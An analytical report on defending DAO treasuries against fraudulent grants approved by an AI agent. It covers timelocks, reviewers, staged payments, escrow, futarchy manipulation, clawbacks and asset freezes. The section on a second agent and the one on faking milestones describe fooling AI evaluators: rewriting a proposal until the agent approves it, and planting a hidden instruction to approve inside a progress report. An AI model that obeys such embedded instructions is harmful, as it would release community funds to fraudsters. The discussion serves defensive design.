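Suppose the amount is A, the waiting time is T, and L is the detection lag. If someone can cancel the payment immediately after discovering the fraud, the expected loss from a fraudulent grant is

Expected loss = A · P(L > T)

where P(L > T) is the chance that discovery takes longer than the wait. To put numbers on this, assume that the lag follows an exponential distribution with an average of 45 days. Then P(L > T) = e^(−T/45), which gives the following results for a fraudulent grant of $600,000.

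| Waiting time | Frauds discovered in time | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | $600,000 |
| 2 days | 4% | $574,000 |
| 7 days | 14% | $514,000 |
| 14 days | 27% | $440,000 |
| 30 days | 49% | $308,000 |

A two-day timelock like the ones at ENS and Compound would hardly help. Catching 90% of frauds would require a delay of about 104 days, which few applicants would accept.

The exponential distribution is an assumption that no data on fraudulent grants support. It implies that members are as likely to discover an undetected fraud on the second day as on the fortieth. But many fake projects may look fine until they miss their first deadline, and members would then catch even fewer of them during a short wait. Cancelling a payment also takes time. If it requires a week-long vote, a 14-day timelock leaves members only seven days to discover the fraud, and the share they catch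 falls from 27% to 14%.

On the other hand, the wait may lead someone to check the payment. Suppose a reviewer examines every queued payment and catches half of the frauds. With a seven-day wait, the expected loss falls to about $257,000, less than with a 30-day wait and no reviewer. So a DAO that can afford a competent reviewer should probably hire one before making everyone wait a month.

### Approved unless someone objects

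*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) defines optimistic governance as a system in which proposals pass by default unless enough people object. This saves members from voting on routine matters, but contentious proposals may get too little scrutiny.

Lido already uses a system like this for some grants. Lido stakes ether for its users, which means it locks up their ether to help run the Ethereum blockchain and earns them a return. Holders of a token called LDO govern Lido. According to Lido's *Governance Stack*, certain multisigs can start a payment from a predefined grants budget, and the payment passes after 72 hours unless holders of 0.5% of all LDO object.

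That is about 5 million tokens, roughly a tenth of the number cast in a June 2025 vote on a major change to Lido's governance, which drew just over 5% of the supply. Blocking a grant is far easier than winning a vote, but a member who discovers a fake team on the third day still has to find the holders of 5 million tokens quickly.

Another version lets a single person block a payment by posting a deposit. Someone, such as a jury, then decides whether the objection is right. If it is, the objector gets the deposit back with a reward; otherwise, the objector loses it. The deposit is meant to discourage careless or malicious objections, because without it a rival could hold up every honest grant in the queue for free.

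The size of the deposit D and the reward R determines how sure an objector needs to be. Someone who thinks the chance of fraud is p can expect to gain by objecting if p · R is more than (1 − p) · D, which means

p > D / (D + R)

If the deposit and the reward are both $6,000, it makes sense to object only when fraud is more likely than not. Raising the reward to $24,000 lowers that threshold to 20%. A DAO could fund the reward by making applicants post deposits too. ENS members have discussed a similar deposit for people who submit proposals, and ENS DAO says the proposer would lose it by default after a veto. But a deposit large enough to fund a useful reward might be more than a small honest team can afford.

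The reward also has to cover the time people spend looking. If checking an application takes $500 worth of someone's time and one application in 50 is fake, the reward must be over $25,000 for checking to be profitable, even if checks always catch fakes. As frauds become rarer, people have less reason to check, and the next fraud is more likely to get through.

### Lido's dual governance

Lido uses a different system for decisions that could harm the people whose ether it holds. These users hold stETH, a token that represents their staked ether, but they may not own any LDO, which they would need to vote. Under dual governance, which Lido introduced in 2025, they can delay a decision by locking their stETH in a contract.

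Lido normally waits at least three days before carrying out a decision. If users lock more than 1% of all stETH, the minimum delay becomes five days and rises linearly with the amount locked, reaching 45 days at 10%. If more than 10% is still locked after 45 days, no decision under the system can go ahead until those users have withdrawn their ether from Lido, a process Lido calls a "rage quit".

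Objectors forfeit nothing if they turn out to be wrong. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* explains that they can take their stETH back after five hours unless a rage quit has begun. In a rage quit, their ether stays locked for a further 60 to 180 days, which discourages leaving. LDO holders can cancel the disputed decision during the delay, so both groups have a reason to negotiate.

This system would not stop a fake grant at Lido. In the discussion under Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the reply to a user's questions was that treasury management "100% doesn't touch" it. It is also unclear how well the system would handle a convincing fake application, which would look harmless. Lido's *Dual Governance* summarises two modelling studies from before the launch. One supported the chosen thresholds. The other suggested lowering the 1% threshold and raising the 10% one, and found that the system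 worked mostly as intended for evidently malicious proposals but might not when the consequences were less clear.

A treasury could still adopt a delay that grows with opposition. In the example, the $600,000 payment could wait three days by default and up to 45 days if enough members objected. Most honest applicants would then get their money quickly, and suspicious members would have time to investigate.

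### Who will look?

A waiting period works only if someone reads the queue, and communities adopt agents largely because members don't read proposals. Still, a delay requires less participation than a vote, since one attentive person may be enough. If 500 members each independently have a 1% chance of reading an application, the chance that at least one reads it is over 99%. But if each reader has only a 5% chance of recognising the fraud, the chance that anyone does falls to 22%. It may be lower still if members assume that someone else has checked.

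One answer is to appoint reviewers. *Creation of a Due Diligence Team (DDT)* (Dacha, 2025) proposed a team of three for NEAR's House of Stake. They would check applicants' backgrounds, earlier grants and related wallets, look for conflicts of interest, and report to the Security Council within seven days. In the example, such reviewers would have had a good chance of discovering that the project's team didn't exist.

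The plan had weaknesses. It requested no budget and would have relied mostly on volunteer reviewers, with a target of 15 reviews in three months. The reviewers could recommend rejection but not veto anything. A critic on the forum wanted fewer bodies, arguing that splitting a responsibility often leads to "neither side taking their job seriously". There is no sign that the plan went to a vote, and its draft number, HSP-004, now belongs to Gus and JPALHUMAIDAN's *NEAR Protocol Membership in UN Blockchain Council*.

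The critic had a point, but the better fix is to put one named person in charge of each review. Compound's well-paid adviser gave an early and accurate warning that did not stop the proposal, so a reviewer should at least be able to extend the delay until the guardian has answered the report. House of Stake could add this power to the seven-day period in which its Security Council can already veto a proposal after the vote.

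### A second agent

A second agent could check every payment, however small, at very little cost. It helps less the more its mistakes overlap with the first agent's. For example, if each agent misses 20% of frauds, 4% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do when they miss the same frauds.

Two copies of one model with the same instructions and documents will be close to the bad end of that range. Models from different companies may also share blind spots, because they learn from much of the same public text and by similar methods. For example, a developer who replied to Dacha in October 2025 reported that several models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and recent Llama models, approved a message praising a financial adviser who had supposedly doubled the writer's money. The models approved it even when prompted to flag possible scams, and caught it only when the prompt described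 that particular scam. This is one person's account, and newer models may do better, but adding a second model from that list would not have helped.

The developer also pointed out that if an agent's model and prompt are public, an applicant can keep rewriting a proposal until the agent approves it. If the checker is public too, the applicant can keep going until both approve. Keeping the checker's prompt secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for members to audit the checker. Another participant suggested a contest in which people try to fool an agent while its developers fix the weaknesses. That would at least give the community a set of attacks to test both agents against.

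Giving the checker different evidence probably matters more than giving it a different model. The first agent reads what the applicant wrote, so the second could search public repositories for copied code, compare the payment address with those of earlier grantees, and look for signs that the team existed before the application. In the example, it might have found the copied code on day 0. The checker should be able to lengthen the delay and call in a person, but not cancel a payment by itself, since it will sometimes suspect honest applicants.

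### Human approval for large grants

A DAO could also require a person to approve every grant above a set amount. To choose the amount, suppose a careful review costs c, a share f of the grants that the agent approves are fraudulent, and the reviewer catches a share s of those. The review then pays for itself if the grant is larger than

c / (f · s)

If a review costs $2,000, 2% of grants are fraudulent and reviewers catch half of the fraudulent ones, the threshold for human review is $200,000. A person would review the $600,000 grant but not most small grants.

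Applicants will learn the threshold. If it is $200,000, someone could stay under it by inventing four teams that each ask for $150,000. The DAO therefore still needs the monthly cap on the agent's total spending.

### What the delay costs honest applicants

A delay holds up every honest applicant, and some have staff to pay while they wait. Suppose a 30-day delay costs an honest team $10,000. By the earlier formula, the same delay saves an average of $292,000 on each fraudulent grant of $600,000, so it is worthwhile only if more than about 3% of approved grants of that size are fraudulent. On each fraudulent grant of $20,000, it would save an average of less than the $10,000 it costs an honest team.

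Waiting can also make an approved payment fail. In January 2026, the ENS treasury had enough of the stablecoin USDC for a proposal when members submitted it, but an automatic transfer then moved about $616,000 out. When the proposal was ready to execute, the treasury had only about $505,000 of the $959,000 required. ENS DAO warned that service providers might be unable to collect money members had already approved. A treasury contract can avoid this by setting the money aside when a payment enters the queue.

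House of Stake's slow process frustrated both proposers and voters, so the organization planned to try a faster one alongside it from May to November 2026 and compare the two. A DAO with a grants agent could instead vary the wait by amount, paying a $5,000 grant after a day and a $600,000 grant after two weeks and a human review. It could also pay large grants in instalments, so an honest team can start work while the rest of the money stays in the treasury.

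## Paying in stages and reclaiming what is unspent

If a DAO pays a grant gradually and members discover a fraud before the last payment, the DAO can still keep whatever the project hasn't received.

A community can pay in stages by putting the money in escrow, where a contract holds it until someone confirms the project has reached an agreed milestone. It can also use a payment stream, which adds a little to the recipient's balance every second. A DAO that pays in its own tokens can make them vest, so recipients earn the right to them over months or years and the DAO can revoke any they haven't yet earned.

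| Method | Who holds the unpaid money | Who certifies progress | What cancelling returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escrow with milestones | An escrow contract | A named person, committee or agent | Everything the contract hasn't released |
| Payment stream | The stream contract, usually funded in advance | Nobody; payment continues until someone cancels | Everything that hasn't yet accrued to the recipient |
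| Revocable vesting | A vesting contract or the DAO | Usually nobody; the tokens vest on a schedule | The unvested tokens |

When someone cancels a stream, the recipient normally keeps what has accrued, even if they have not withdrawn it, but a DAO can set stricter terms. According to the *2024 Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024), the DAO behind the Arbitrum blockchain planned to take back tokens left unclaimed in streams from one of its grant programmes.

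Vesting gives recipients a reason to behave well if they expect the tokens to be worth more later. A fraudster who sells each batch as soon as it arrives has no such reason, so vesting only delays their payment.

A power to revoke can also worry honest recipients. The Block's *Merit Circle DAO proposal seeks to 'trim the fat'* describes a plan to take back more than 5.5 million tokens from YGG, an early investor, and refund what YGG had paid. The dispute was over how much YGG had done for the DAO, and nobody alleged a fake identity or stolen money.

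### What the fraud has cost by day 45

Let U be the amount the DAO pays up front, r the amount it pays per day after that, and L the number of days until someone stops the payments. By then the project has received

Exposure = U + r · L

up to the full size of the grant. If the DAO instead pays an amount p every d days, starting on day 0, it has made one payment plus another for each full period since, so

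Exposure = p · (1 + ⌊L/d⌋)

where ⌊L/d⌋ is L/d rounded down. For the $600,000 grant in the example, this gives the following results.

| Schedule | Paid by day 45 | Still recoverable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lump sum on day 0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Six monthly payments of $100,000, starting on day 0 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Six monthly payments of $100,000, starting on day 30 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
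| Stream over 180 days | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| $100,000 up front, then $500,000 streamed over 180 days | $225,000 | $375,000 |

L includes the time it takes to cancel. If only a week-long vote can stop the 180-day stream, the project collects about $23,000 more while members vote. A guardian who can suspend a stream would prevent most of that.

With the same average detection lag of 45 days, the expected loss is about $147,000 for the stream and $202,000 for monthly payments from day 0. Holding back the whole grant for 30 days gave an expected loss of $308,000 and made an honest team wait a month for any money. Staged payment therefore looks better for both the community and honest teams.

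That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of staged payment. A fraudster who is still waiting for money has more reason to keep the project looking legitimate than one who has been paid in full and can disappear. If that doubled the average lag to 90 days, the expected loss on the stream would rise to about $259,000.

A DAO can also calculate the payment rate from the loss it is willing to accept. To lose no more than $60,000 to a fraud that takes 45 days to discover, it could pay at most $1,333 a day, with nothing up front. At that rate, an honest team would need 450 days to collect $600,000, which is too slow if it has to hire five developers in the first month.

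### An escrow standard for agents

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common escrow contract for jobs that AI agents commission or carry out on Ethereum. The standard dates from February 2026 and was still a draft in late November.

Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client creates the job, names the evaluator, sets an expiry date and pays the budget into the contract. When the provider finishes, it submits a reference to the work, such as a short digital fingerprint of a file. The evaluator then either completes the job, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client. If the evaluator does neither before the expiry date, anyone can trigger a refund.

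Once the client has funded a job, it can't take the money back on its own. This protects a provider who has started work, but it makes it harder for a DAO to recover its money after discovering a fraud. Suppose the DAO funds a series of 30-day jobs worth $100,000 each, and the evaluator has approved the first. On day 45, the project has $100,000 and another $100,000 is in escrow. Members can refuse to fund a third job, but they need the evaluator to reject the second to recover the money in escrow. If they can't reach the evaluator, they have to wait for the job to expire, and the project gets the money if the job is approved before then.

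Each of these jobs has only one payout, so the DAO would need six of them for six milestones. A participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* asked for linked jobs because some work has several phases.

The evaluator is the most important choice in the contract. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject any work, and the standard includes no way to dispute the decision. The standard also lets the client be the evaluator, so if the DAO's agent creates the job and names itself, the agent that accepted the application will also judge the work. Members can avoid this by requiring the agent to name an address it doesn't control, such as a multisig or a contract that runs its own checks.

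The sample code that accompanies the standard also includes an optional evaluator fee, which the contract pays only if the evaluator approves the job. With a 1% fee, an evaluator would earn $1,000 for approving a $100,000 milestone and nothing for rejecting a fraudulent one. A DAO should pay the same fee whether the evaluator approves or rejects the work.

Another participant in the discussion of *ERC-8183* suggested making evaluators put down a deposit, which they would lose for bad decisions, and assigning them partly at random so that the client couldn't pick an accomplice. To deter a bribe, the deposit must be larger than the bribe divided by the chance of being caught. An evaluator who is offered $20,000 and has a one in four chance of being caught would need a deposit of more than $80,000. Deposits do less to prevent honest evaluators from being fooled by a convincing fake. Developers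 have proposed other ways of checking an evaluator's judgement, including cryptographic proofs and sealed hardware, but none is a settled standard yet (CryptoSlate, 2026).

### Faking the first milestones

Faced with staged payments, a fraudster will probably fake the early stages. First milestones tend to be things like a design document, a website or a demonstration, and AI tools can produce all of these in an afternoon. If a fake costs c, the payment is p and the evaluator accepts it with probability s, another attempt is worthwhile whenever

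s · p > c

If a project receives $100,000 at each stage and a fake costs $5,000 to produce, a fraudster can expect to profit even if the evaluator rejects 94 fakes out of 100.

The DAO can move more of the money to later milestones that are harder to fake, such as a working product with users who have no connection to the team. But honest teams then have to finance most of the work themselves, which is hardest for the teams that most need a grant.

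An AI evaluator makes faking easier if it has the same weakness at every stage. Suppose the DAO pays $100,000 on day 0 and the evaluator must approve each of five later payments of the same size. If the evaluator has an independent 50% chance of catching the fraud at each check, the project collects about $197,000 on average. If instead half of all frauds fool the evaluator every time and it always catches the rest at the first check, the average rises to $350,000. The evaluator still catches half of all frauds at the first check, but later checks catch none of the others. If the evaluator is the same agent that approved the application, the fraud has already fooled it once, so the DAO could easily lose the full $600,000.

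The fraudster also learns from each payment. Once the evaluator has accepted one progress report, the next can copy its structure and type of evidence. A report might also contain a hidden instruction to approve it. In the draft standard, rejecting a job is final. This prevents repeated attempts at the same payment only if the agent can't create a new job for the same work.

So the evaluator, like a second agent checking payments, needs evidence from outside the team. At this stage it could also run the submitted code or ask a supposed partner to confirm the partnership. A person should probably check at least one early milestone, while most of the money is still in escrow. If the team disputes the result, someone else will have to judge it.

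### Ranger Finance

At least one community has taken back money that was being paid out in stages, after accusing the project of deceit. Ranger Finance, which ran a trading service on the Solana blockchain, sold tokens to the public in January 2026 through MetaDAO, a fundraising platform. According to *The Bull Case for $META*, a favourable account by the investor Pine Analytics, teams on MetaDAO can spend only a monthly allowance from what they raise. The rest stays in a treasury, which token holders can decide to liquidate, closing it and sharing what is left.

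Buyers offered more than $86 million over the four-day sale, although Ranger's minimum was $6 million. The company kept $8 million, selling tokens at $0.80 each. SolanaFloor's *$RNGR Buyback Proposal Sparks Debate on Ownership Coins* reports that within three days the token was almost 19% below the sale price, and some holders had proposed spending $2 million of the treasury on buying tokens back. The founders called the idea short-term. Others in the community said it would only provide "exit liquidity", meaning money that lets disappointed buyers sell their tokens.

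On 3 March, holders proposed liquidating the treasury, saying the team had misstated its results before the sale. 0xResearch's *Kraken cracks the Fed* gives the claimed figures as $5 billion in trading volume and $2 million in revenue, and the actual figures as $2 billion and about $500,000. According to the proposal, the team had presented optimistic projections as results. The holders also argued that many of Ranger's users used it only to earn free tokens.

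The team dropped its own buyback plan and let the vote go ahead. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and about $5.04 million in USDC came out of the treasury and the pool that supported trading in the token. Holders who wanted a share had until 12 March to withdraw their tokens from other services, according to SolanaFloor's Japanese-language report on the liquidation. Ranger's code and brand went back to its parent company, Glint House.

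The recovered money was about 63% of what Ranger had raised. Some of the rest may also have gone to holders, because the project had set aside $2 million to support the price by buying tokens from people who wanted to sell. If Ranger had received all $8 million on the first day, holders would have had to ask a company short of cash to return it.

Ranger first said it would continue with fewer products, but in May its co-founder, Barrett Williams, announced that it was closing. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance Winds Down After Delayed Funding, Treasury Liquidation & Drift Exploit* gives his account. The sale happened later than planned, and by the time it closed the company had only about two months of money left. The liquidation then upset its plans for staff and suppliers, and a hack of Drift, a service Ranger relied on, used up its remaining capital. Some employees and suppliers went unpaid.

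Supporters of the liquidation saw it as proof that investors on MetaDAO can recover money when a team doesn't deliver. Critics thought the holders were impatient. They argued that new companies need time, and that good founders might avoid a platform where holders can close them down within two months. The founder of another Solana project said MetaDAO had simply moved the risk of being cheated from investors to founders.

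Both sides have a point. If the holders' figures are right, buyers thought they were funding a company with four times Ranger's real revenue, and it is hard to see why they should have kept funding it. But no court or independent reviewer established fraud, and the liquidation also hurt people who probably had nothing to do with the revenue figures. Ranger was a real company with a working product. A project with an invented team would have no staff to leave unpaid, so the case for taking the money back would be much easier to make.

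### How a decision market chooses

MetaDAO's projects make these decisions through a decision market, also known as futarchy. While a proposal is open, people trade the project's token in two temporary markets. Trades in the PASS market count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the FAIL market only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average PASS price is higher than the average FAIL price by a set margin.

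Ranger's margin was 3%. If the token had averaged $0.70 in the FAIL market, the liquidation would have needed a PASS price above $0.721. The actual gap was around 7%, so the result was fairly clear.

The prices show whether traders expect the token to be worth more after a liquidation, not whether anyone lied. If a token trades at $0.70 and the treasury holds $0.75 for each one, liquidating is profitable even if the team is honest. Pine Analytics found that traders on MetaDAO nearly always accepted buybacks when a token traded for less than its share of the treasury. A false claim about revenue makes a low price more likely, but so does a fall in the whole market.

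A decision market might also fail to recover the money from a single grant. In the example, the DAO starts with $20 million. It ends up with $19.85 million if it cancels the 180-day stream on day 45, and $19.4 million if it lets the stream run. Assuming the DAO's tokens are worth the same as its treasury, cancelling raises their value by about 2.3%. That is less than Ranger's 3% margin, so the proposal to cancel would fail even if everyone knew the project was fake. A DAO that uses decision markets therefore needs a lower margin for cancelling grants, or a guardian who can cancel them without a market.

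Fraudsters could also use these markets to get money in the first place. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways to do it, all with a margin of 2%. In one, somebody proposes that the DAO pay their own company $1 million for useless advice. Traders think the token would be worth $0.98 if this passed and $1.00 if it failed. The proposer buys PASS tokens at $1.02 to hold the price there, losing four cents on each. If other traders sell the proposer 10 million tokens, the scheme costs $400,000 and brings in $1 million. It loses money only if they sell more than 25 million. If the proposal fails, the PASS trades don't count, so the proposer loses little more than the cost of submitting it.

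A proposer can also treat the promised work as optional. For example, they might ask for $300,000 for a partnership that would cost $180,000 to arrange, then support the PASS price and wait to see how many people sell. If supporting the price costs only $120,000, they take the payment and skip the work. If it would cost more than $180,000, they do the work, which makes the high price fair.

A vague proposal can deter sceptics who would otherwise sell. In one example, a sceptic is 60% sure that a secretive $750,000 deal is bad. Selling a million PASS tokens would earn $26,000 if the sceptic is right and lose $60,000 if the hidden details turn out to be good. The sale would lose $8,400 on average, so the sceptic doesn't trade and the bad deal may pass.

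Timing also affects the price of PASS tokens. Suppose a $600,000 campaign has a 20% chance of being worth $1.2 million and is otherwise worth $100,000, so it loses $280,000 on average. If traders will learn its value while the market is open, they expect it to pass mainly when the news is good, and they price PASS tokens higher. A supplier could also threaten to withdraw its services if the DAO rejects an overpriced contract, which lowers the FAIL price instead of raising the PASS price.

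A commenter on the post, who holds tokens in a DAO called Kleros, doubted that the problem is so serious in practice. They said they would value the token 5 to 10% lower if the DAO approved a proposal that extracted 1 or 2%, since more such proposals would probably follow. Marking it down this way would make manipulation more expensive. The post's author answered that the same margin applies to each new proposal, so one bad approval needn't lead to others. I expect the commenter to be right about blatant cases and the author about small ones, which few people will bother to trade against.

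A team facing liquidation could use the same trick to block a clawback. With PASS at $0.749 and FAIL at $0.70, it could do so by holding the FAIL price at about $0.727. If other traders sold the team 5 million tokens, this would cost roughly $136,000, which the team might accept to keep access to a $5 million treasury.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends reviewers who can reject vague or abusive proposals before trading starts. These reviewers could favour their own proposals, so the DAO would again have to trust a small group.

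A contract must also be able to carry out the market's decision. Solana Compass' *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks* describes a buyout that won market approval in 2026 but never happened, partly because its instructions to the blockchain were invalid. Ranger's holders avoided this problem because the money was already in a treasury that the market controlled.

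### Asking for grants back at Arbitrum

Arbitrum's DAO has tried to recover money by ordinary votes, both from individual grantees and from a whole programme.

| Case | Sought | Returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapse, 2024 | About 750,000 ARB | 753,316 ARB |
| Furucombo, 2024 | About 59,500 ARB | 47,870 ARB |
| Gaming programme, 2025 proposal | Most of about $86 million | Nothing; the programme continued |
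| Gaming programme, 2026 wind-down | 143.7 million ARB and an initial $7 million | 129.18 million ARB and $7 million |

Synapse and Furucombo had received ARB, Arbitrum's token, to pass on to their users as rewards. Synapse moved 750,000 ARB to three addresses that delegated their votes to one of its co-founders. It said nobody had used those votes, and returned the tokens after members complained.

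The Furucombo case took longer. The Arbitrum Foundation, which administers the grants, said in *Potential Misuse of Funds* that Furucombo had sent its ARB to accounts at the exchange Kraken, had not published a final report, and had failed to return the money after private requests. On 11 July 2024 the foundation gave Furucombo a week to respond publicly. Furucombo missed the deadline, and members began voting on whether to ban it from future programmes.

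The *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024) records that Furucombo returned 47,870 ARB on 22 July, four days before the vote ended. Members banned it anyway, with 95.2% in favour, according to Arbitrum Foundation's *Furucombo's Misuse of Funds* (2024). The vote could not move any tokens. Furucombo probably returned them because of the publicity, the grant agreement it had signed, and the foundation's statement that it might sue.

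An agreement like this can include a clawback clause, in which the recipient agrees in advance that the DAO may demand money back under certain conditions. For a grants agent, those conditions should at least include false statements in the application. The foundation's lessons suggest other terms: a deadline for returning unspent money, a separate address for each grant so that members can follow the spending, and a named authority to decide what counts as misuse. The foundation also suggested paying in stages, with each payment depending on whether the project had done what it proposed.

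Recovery would be harder in the example than in these cases. Synapse and Furucombo were known businesses with reputations to protect, and they still had most of the money. A ban wouldn't deter a made-up team, because it could apply again under another name. Enforcing a clause against someone who refuses to pay would require going to court.

The gaming programme involved far more money. In 2024 the DAO allocated 225 million ARB to it, worth about $215 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO considers proposal to defund 'Gaming Catalyst Program'* (2025). By March 2025, DL News put the value at about $86 million, mostly because the token's price had fallen. That month, NathanVDH and GFXlabs proposed in *[Non-Constitutional] GCP Clawback* to take back everything the programme hadn't spent or committed. They complained of slow progress and poor reporting but did not allege fraud.

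GFX Labs said nobody would have needed a clawback if the DAO had paid the programme quarterly or annually. Opponents worried that businesses would avoid Arbitrum if members could reverse a funding decision after nine months. They also said an investment fund needs years to show results. Later in *[Non-Constitutional] GCP Clawback*, GFX Labs suggested defining in advance the events that would pause investment or require a new vote, such as a large investment in a company that turned out to be fraudulent. This seems a good compromise, because grantees would know beforehand how they could lose their funding.

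The programme survived until July 2026, when members voted, with its own team's support, to wind it down. The order in which the money came back fits the exposure rule. The Arbitrum Foundation had been releasing the ARB to the programme gradually and still held 86.18 million. Arbitrum OpCo's *AGV Windown Process Updates* (2026) shows that this ARB reached the treasury on 7 July, five days after the vote. Another 42.99 million ARB, which the programme had held, followed on 21 July. About $10 million was already in 15 investments that the DAO can't easily sell, and Arbitrum Foundation's *AGV Wind-Down* gives no date for recovering any of it.

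## Freezing money after it has been paid out

Once the applicants have the $600,000, the DAO's own contracts can't move it, but someone outside the DAO may be able to freeze it. A freeze stops the money from leaving its current address. This doesn't return the money, but it preserves the chance of recovering it while the community proves the fraud.

### Who can freeze what

The companies that issue stablecoins have the most direct power to freeze funds. The two largest are Tether, which issues USDT, and Circle, which issues USDC. BlockSec's *Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk and Treasury Security Management Whitepaper* (2026) explains that both companies built a blacklist into their tokens' contracts. When the company adds an address to the blacklist, the contract blocks transfers of the token from that address, even though the holder still has the private key.

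According to its Access Denial Policy, Circle can block only whole addresses, not individual tokens. If the recipient has put the stablecoins into a shared trading pool, blocking the pool's address would trap everyone else's money too. Circle reserves the right to object to orders that cover a shared address.

An exchange can suspend a customer's account because it holds the keys to its customers' deposits. But exchanges often keep many customers' deposits in one wallet, so a victim has to identify the account, not just the wallet. In Hong Kong, someone who claimed to have lost about HK$112 million (roughly $14 million) traced some of it to a Binance wallet and got an injunction over that wallet. *Hong Kong Court Discharges Proprietary Injunction Against Binance Hot Wallet* (2025), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the law firm that represented Binance, reports that the court lifted the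 injunction. The claimant had not told the court about Binance's explanation that it couldn't freeze the wallet in that way and that the wallet held many users' money.

Tokens that represent assets held elsewhere also depend on a company. WBTC, for example, represents bitcoin held by the custodian BitGo. BlockSec notes that administrators like BitGo may suspend transfers or redemptions.

A few blockchains have a security council with power over every address. On some others, the validators (the operators who confirm transactions) can agree to block an address or reassign its funds. But nobody can freeze ether on Ethereum or bitcoin on Bitcoin if the owner keeps it in a private wallet.

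### How much of the Binance money froze

The largest test of these powers began on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* reports that the analysis firm TRM Labs tracked transfers on ten blockchains and that most of the money left in about 20 minutes.

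Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within 30 minutes of the incident, according to The Paypers. That time could be longer or shorter depending on whether one counts from the first theft or from the alarm. In a US government statement reproduced in Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*, a Secret Service official said investigators had identified and frozen funds "within minutes of the hack". The security council of the Arbitrum blockchain acted at 00:08 UTC on 30 October. Some reports give the date as 29 October because it was still that evening in New York.

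Estimates of the total frozen also vary. The last column divides each amount by Binance's own figure for the loss, $6.34 billion.

| Who gave the figure | Amount | What it covers | Share of the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRM Labs | $2.67 billion | Stablecoins that four issuers blocked | 42% |
| US Justice Department, 12 November | Over $2.7 billion | Money that companies and governments froze | 43% |
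| Binance, by 18 November | $2.85 billion | Money that others froze or intercepted | 45% |
| US Justice Department, 23 November | Over $2.9 billion | Money frozen, seized or returned with US help | 46% |
| Binance, 5 November | Over $3 billion | Everything frozen across the industry | 47% |

Some of the variation probably comes from differing figures for how much Circle froze. Early reports said more than $800 million, but The Block's *DOJ seeks $1.17 billion in USDC tied to Binance hack* (2026) gives a higher total, based on balances in a later court complaint. Companies and councils appear to have frozen a little under half of the stolen money.

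That share mostly reflects which assets Binance held. In The Block's *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order from Abu Dhabi court* (2026), Tom Robinson of the analysis firm Elliptic estimates that the hackers still held roughly $3.3 billion in bitcoin, ether and XRP, which no one can freeze. The rest of the loss was about $3.04 billion, and $2.85 billion of that, or 94%, was frozen. (TRM Labs' lower estimate of $2.4 billion counts only bitcoin and ether.) So issuers froze nearly all the money that was still in tokens they controlled, at least in a case where everyone knew about the theft almost immediately.

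### How the rest gets away

The simplest way to escape a freeze is to swap stablecoins for an asset without an issuer. A thief may accept a poor price to do this quickly. If they think there is a 30% chance that the issuer will block their address before they can sell at the normal price, they are better off on average selling immediately at any discount below 30%.

A thief can also deposit tokens with a lending service, borrow ether against them and never repay the loan. The lender is left with the tokens, which may be worthless, and freezing them later would hurt the lender more than the thief. The attacker who robbed Kelp DAO in April 2026 borrowed this way against another kind of token at the lending service Aave, which left Aave with about $190 million in bad debt.

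Thieves also benefit from speed. Global Ledger's *Laundering Race 2025* (2026) found that in the fastest case in the second half of 2025, stolen funds reached an exchange or a mixer (a service that combines many people's money to hide where it came from) two minutes after they first moved. In the first half of the year, the fastest case took 48 seconds. According to Elliptic's count, reported in Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack*, the Binance thieves used more than 20,000 wallets and at least 65,000 transactions within a week.

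Moving money doesn't always make it safer for the thief, though. Each transfer is public and, as Robinson points out, gives investigators another chance to catch the money. Binance now circulates a list of 26,000 wallet addresses so that exchanges and issuers can recognise the funds when they arrive, but few people would maintain a list like that for a $600,000 grant.

### Arbitrum's freeze in April 2026

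Arbitrum One, a blockchain that runs on top of Ethereum, is an exception to the rule that nobody can freeze ether. On 18 April 2026, an attacker took 116,500 rsETH tokens, worth about $292 million in total, from a bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains) used by Kelp DAO. Late on 20 April, Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,765.67 ETH of the proceeds, worth about $71 million, or 24% of the loss.

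The forum announcement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), dates the freeze to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April. But The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) came out at 12:26 am on 21 April, so the freeze must have happened at 11:26 pm Eastern time on 20 April. It was already 21 April in UTC, which probably explains the mistake.

The council needs nine of its twelve members to sign an emergency action. Their method relied on the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum One. Normally, the Inbox won't let one person send a message in someone else's name. The council made three changes in a single transaction:

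1. It upgraded the Inbox, adding a function that could impersonate any sender.
2. It used that function to send an order from the attacker's address, moving the ether to an address that only Arbitrum's governance can release funds from.
3. It restored the original Inbox.

Arbitrum One carried out the order without the attacker's private key, as if the attacker had given it. Other users' balances stayed the same. If the attacker had moved the ether to Ethereum before Monday night, the council couldn't have reached it.

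Releasing the ether takes much longer. Goverland (2026) gives the timetable from the release proposal.

| Step | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Forum discussion | 7 |
| Informal vote | 7 |
| Delay before the binding vote | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14, or 16 if it reaches quorum late |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Confirming the message to Ethereum | At least 7 |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 |
| Total | About 49 |

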